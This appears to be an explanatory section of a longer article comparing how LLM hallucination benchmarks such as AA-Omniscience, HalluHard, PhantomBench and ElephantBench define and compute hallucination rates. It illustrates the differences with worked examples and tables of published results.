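Accuracy alone can make a careful model look worse, so newer tests of factual knowledge also report how often models invent answers. These tests divide the number of invented answers by different totals, so the same replies can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### One set of replies, several measures

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 45.

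| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ all replies that were not right | 100% | 10% |
| Net score | Right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions | 20 | 45 |
| Errors among specific answers | Wrong answers ÷ right and wrong answers | 40% | 9% |

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the first three of these measures in a benchmark of difficult specialist questions. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it doesn't give the right one. Model A's rate is 100% because it never declined, although most of its answers were right.

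This rate can rise as a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose model B now correctly answers 40 of the 45 questions it previously declined, for a total of 90 right, 5 wrong and 5 declined. Its hallucination rate rises from 10% to 50% with no new errors, because the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is the denominator, falls from 50 to 10. The rate is therefore a poor way to compare models with very different numbers of correct answers.

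PhantomBench defines the hallucination rate as the share of all replies that don't abstain. Model B's rate would be 55% under this definition, because its 50 right answers would also count as hallucinations. The formula makes sense only for invented concepts, about which no specific answer can be right.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) scores long replies mostly by counting individual claims. A reply with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim has a hallucination rate of 10% by this method, but it counts as a hallucination in a test that scores whole replies. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, about 65% of ten-claim replies would contain at least one false claim.

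### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience*, an announcement by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications. Jackson and colleagues, who wanted facts that only an expert would know, tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure they were hard enough. Such facts aren't necessarily rare in training text, since a detail of software documentation can be obscure to most people and still appear on many websites.

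The models answer without tools or documents. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so models may invent more in everyday use. Another model then grades each reply as correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). The two main formulas are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

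Partly correct answers lower a model's accuracy but don't count as hallucinations. For example, if the question asks for the heating value of coal coke and the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent about numbers. An answer of "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as partly correct when the reference answer is 28.

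The table shows four of the launch results. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of specific answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
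| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch. But its specific answers were wrong about as often as those from GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. Haiku declined many more questions and answered far fewer correctly. A user who asks many questions will therefore get fewer false answers from Haiku than from GPT-5, but has no more reason to trust any one answer it gives.

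Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a new version that leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Most models score lower on the new version, so its results aren't directly comparable with those at launch. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now reports a best accuracy of 68% and a best net score of 54. The change of questions can't explain the improvement since launch, because it made the test harder.

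Training on the published questions probably can't explain it either. The company released 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the new version averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so the models gained no visible advantage from the public set.

The most accurate model still invents answers more often than at least one other model. The table's approximate figures and upper limits are calculated from the published figures.

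| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | 4% | at most 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is much higher because it is calculated as a share of only the 32% of questions that the model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 5% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon made even fewer errors, but it failed to give a fully correct answer to at least half of the questions, mostly because it declined or gave a partial answer.

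Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The net score deducts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead. Claude Fable 5.1 would then score about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56, too close to separate after rounding. If each error lost three points, Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2.

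Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's overall ranking of models. This is a step towards the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for mainstream benchmarks, though a model can still offset invented answers with good results on the other eight tests.

### SimpleQA

The same difficulty with hallucination rates appears in the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported for four commercial models, apparently tested without search. By AA-Omniscience's formula, Gemini 3 Pro would have the highest hallucination rate, about 97%, because it almost never declined to answer, even though it gave the smallest share of wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5's rate would be only 48%.

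SimpleQA is still hard for models that rely only on their weights, but search has made it easy. Each question has one short, stable answer, and a system with search often needs only to find a page that states it. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o with search reached 90% and GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%. About 3% of the test's answers are probably wrong, so these systems have little room left to improve on it.

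Tests of longer writing have a similar limit when the subjects are well documented. On LongFact, which checks individual claims in long answers, models in the GPT-5 family have reached a hallucination rate of about 1%, even without search. HalluHard was designed to remain difficult even when models can search the web.

### HalluHard

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 on legal cases, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and writes follow-up questions until the conversation has three replies. The instructions require a citation for every factual claim. One question asks what authoritative guidelines say about protein kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs.

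In the three subjects other than programming, a judging system takes up to five claims from each reply, looks for the source each one cites and reads it, including PDF files where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as cited or does not fully support the claim. Programming replies seldom cite sources, so the judge instead looks for software packages, functions and options that don't exist, and counts the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds one.

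Fan and colleagues ran each model on only 500 of the 950 conversations to save money. The table gives the hallucination rates of the two strongest model families.

| Subject | What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | Claims | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | Claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
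| Medical guidelines | Claims | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | Whole replies | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | Mixed | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5's headline hallucination rate is about 60% without search and 30% with it. These averages combine rates for individual claims with rates for whole replies. For claims alone, in the first three subjects, the rates are about 71% without search and 31% with it.

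Even the 71% doesn't mean that most of what the model wrote was false, because a claim that correctly explains how a drug works but cites the wrong guideline counts as a hallucination. Without search, a model has to recall both a fact and a document that states it. The fact may be common, but its association with a particular document is often rare, so HalluHard mostly measures how well models recall sources. This is an important difference from LongFact, where the rate was 1%.

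The judge also makes mistakes. Two people checked whether sources supported more than 120 claims about research, and they agreed 92.5% of the time. The judge's verdict matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. Errors at that level could shift a model's rate by several points, but they couldn't account for a rate of 84%.

The programming results fit the effect of frequency. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of its replies about Python, one of the most common programming languages, but in 62% of those about Elixir and 63% about Scala. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which hallucinated in 20%, 23% and 29% of its replies, respectively.

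Models also repeat errors from earlier replies. In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256. In programming, the hallucination rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task.

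Reasoning helped some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The rate for Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. All the models date from December 2025 or earlier, and AA-Omniscience scores have risen a lot since then, so current assistants may do much better.

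### What search changes

Search prevents invented sources much better than it prevents invented details. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share not supported by their source from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

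Fan and colleagues think this is because paper titles are repeated all over the web, while a paper's detailed findings often appear only in its full text. The models could not open PDF files from search results, so they may have found the right paper without being able to read it. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from its choice of sources.

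Search did not help in every case. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose slightly with search on, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A model also has to choose the right search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. A model must also recognise when it needs to search, and a cautious model with modest knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be more useful for this than a less cautious model with more knowledge.

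Jung and Gonen noticed that search often led assistants to decline questions about invented concepts, but they also describe where search is likely to fail. A search for a rare but real term may return a few pages, and the model can still add invented details. In languages other than English, a search may find so little that the model declines questions about things that exist. Some organisations, for example in health care or national security, can't let a model send queries to the web.

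### Real but obscure subjects compared with invented ones

In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions to test whether models go wrong because they tend to invent answers or because obscure facts are hard to recall precisely. HalluHard's long answers don't separate these causes. Some questions asked about real but little-known artworks or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that don't exist. A typical question asked for an artwork's dimensions or a paper's DOI, the code that identifies it online.

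The models hallucinated more on the real items and abstained more on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure real items leave some traces in the weights, which encourage the model to guess, while invented items leave none. This resembles the case of the half-familiar names discussed earlier. A paper with 40 citations appears by title in at least 40 reference lists, many of which omit its DOI, so a model could easily recognise the title without having learned the DOI.

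This result is compatible with PhantomBench, in which Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare ones. A correlation doesn't show whether models abstain equally often on both. Suppose three models decline 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented concepts, and 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is perfect, even though every model declines questions about rare concepts 30 percentage points less often.

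The two studies also chose their real subjects differently. PhantomBench's rare concepts appeared at most 15 times in its text collection. Many of HalluHard's papers are probably better known, so they are more likely to be half-familiar to the models. Seven of the eight models in the PhantomBench comparison were also fairly small, while HalluHard mostly tested leading commercial models and large open ones.

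The invented subjects in HalluHard may also have been too easy to spot. They include a mountain called Everbriar and a protein called Translocase-Z, which sound made up, unlike the names in PhantomBench that human raters found plausible. Each group in Fan and colleagues' experiment also had only 50 questions, so the result for any one model has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points.

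A reasonable reading of both studies is that tests with invented names show which models are more cautious about rare subjects, but probably overstate how often a model will decline when asked about a real subject it has only partly learned. Reasoning again had mixed effects on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning, especially on real but obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

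### Ambiguous names

Some answers marked as errors are correct for a different person with the same name. Suppose the botanist Halvard Quenby shares a name with a better-known ski jumper. The question "Where was Halvard Quenby born?" then has two correct answers, but the answer key lists only one.

In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found that 8–30% of the questions about long-tail subjects in PopQA and two similar question sets used a name that more than one subject shares. If 30% of a test's questions were ambiguous between two equally likely subjects, a model that could answer correctly about either subject would still lose about 15 percentage points of accuracy, because it would answer about the wrong one half the time.

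When the researchers reworded the questions to make clear which subject each one was about, accuracy improved by up to 24.7%. Older results on PopQA therefore probably understate what models can recall about obscure subjects, though accuracy falls too steeply as subjects become less popular for ambiguity to explain the whole drop.

Systems with search gained more from the rewording than models answering from their weights alone, probably because a search for a shared name returns pages about the wrong person, and a description such as "the botanist" helps the system find the right ones. Retrieving more documents did not by itself improve the results. When the researchers supplied exactly the right information, the systems were highly accurate, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant document and keeping out misleading ones.

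### Facts with conflicting accounts

Most tests also assume that each question has one accepted answer, but sources disagree about many facts, especially dates and numbers. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test called ElephantBench from such disagreements. In one example, a film website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and a poetry website gives 27 August.

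The researchers began with web documents that a standard quality filter would discard, because developers are less likely to give such text extra weight in training. A model compared related documents and flagged contradictions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these contradictions. The researchers kept 1,094 questions after a search agent and human reviewers confirmed that authoritative sources outside the original documents supported both answers.

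The models answered without search. A reply fails if it includes a wrong answer or gives none of the documented answers. Otherwise, it counts as complete if it gives all of them and partial if it gives only some. The table shows five of the 32 models.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
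| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion weights | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models failed completely on only 2–3% of ElephantBench questions, compared with the 32% of AA-Omniscience questions that even Claude Fable 5.1 didn't get right. The low ElephantBench figure doesn't mean that models know nearly all obscure facts, because every question has at least two acceptable answers, which makes partial success easier. The benchmark also required authoritative support, which excluded facts recorded on only one obscure page, and it includes well-known subjects such as Mother Teresa.

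A model that gives only one account may still have stored the other, since it may have recalled both and decided that one was wrong. In two cases that Pan and colleagues examined, a model gave both accounts without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and left out the other. Leaving one out could sometimes be the better answer, since at most one date of birth can be right, and the researchers acknowledge that some accounts may come from mistakes in the sources. Overall, though, reasoning made complete answers more common in several large models, by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

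Frequency seems to affect which account a model gives. Pan and colleagues counted the documents on each side of every disagreement in their web collection. When the more common account had more support, models failed less often but gave more partial answers. When the less common account had more support, they gave complete answers more often and partial answers less often. This is only an association, because the researchers had to use their own collection in place of the models' training text, which most developers don't publish.

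The share of complete answers also varied by subject: 38.7% for people, organisations and events, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products. Prices and vote counts probably appear on fewer pages than details of well-known people's lives. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave a complete answer.

A test that accepts only one answer would count one of Mother Teresa's two dates as a hallucination, even if the model had recalled it accurately from its training text.
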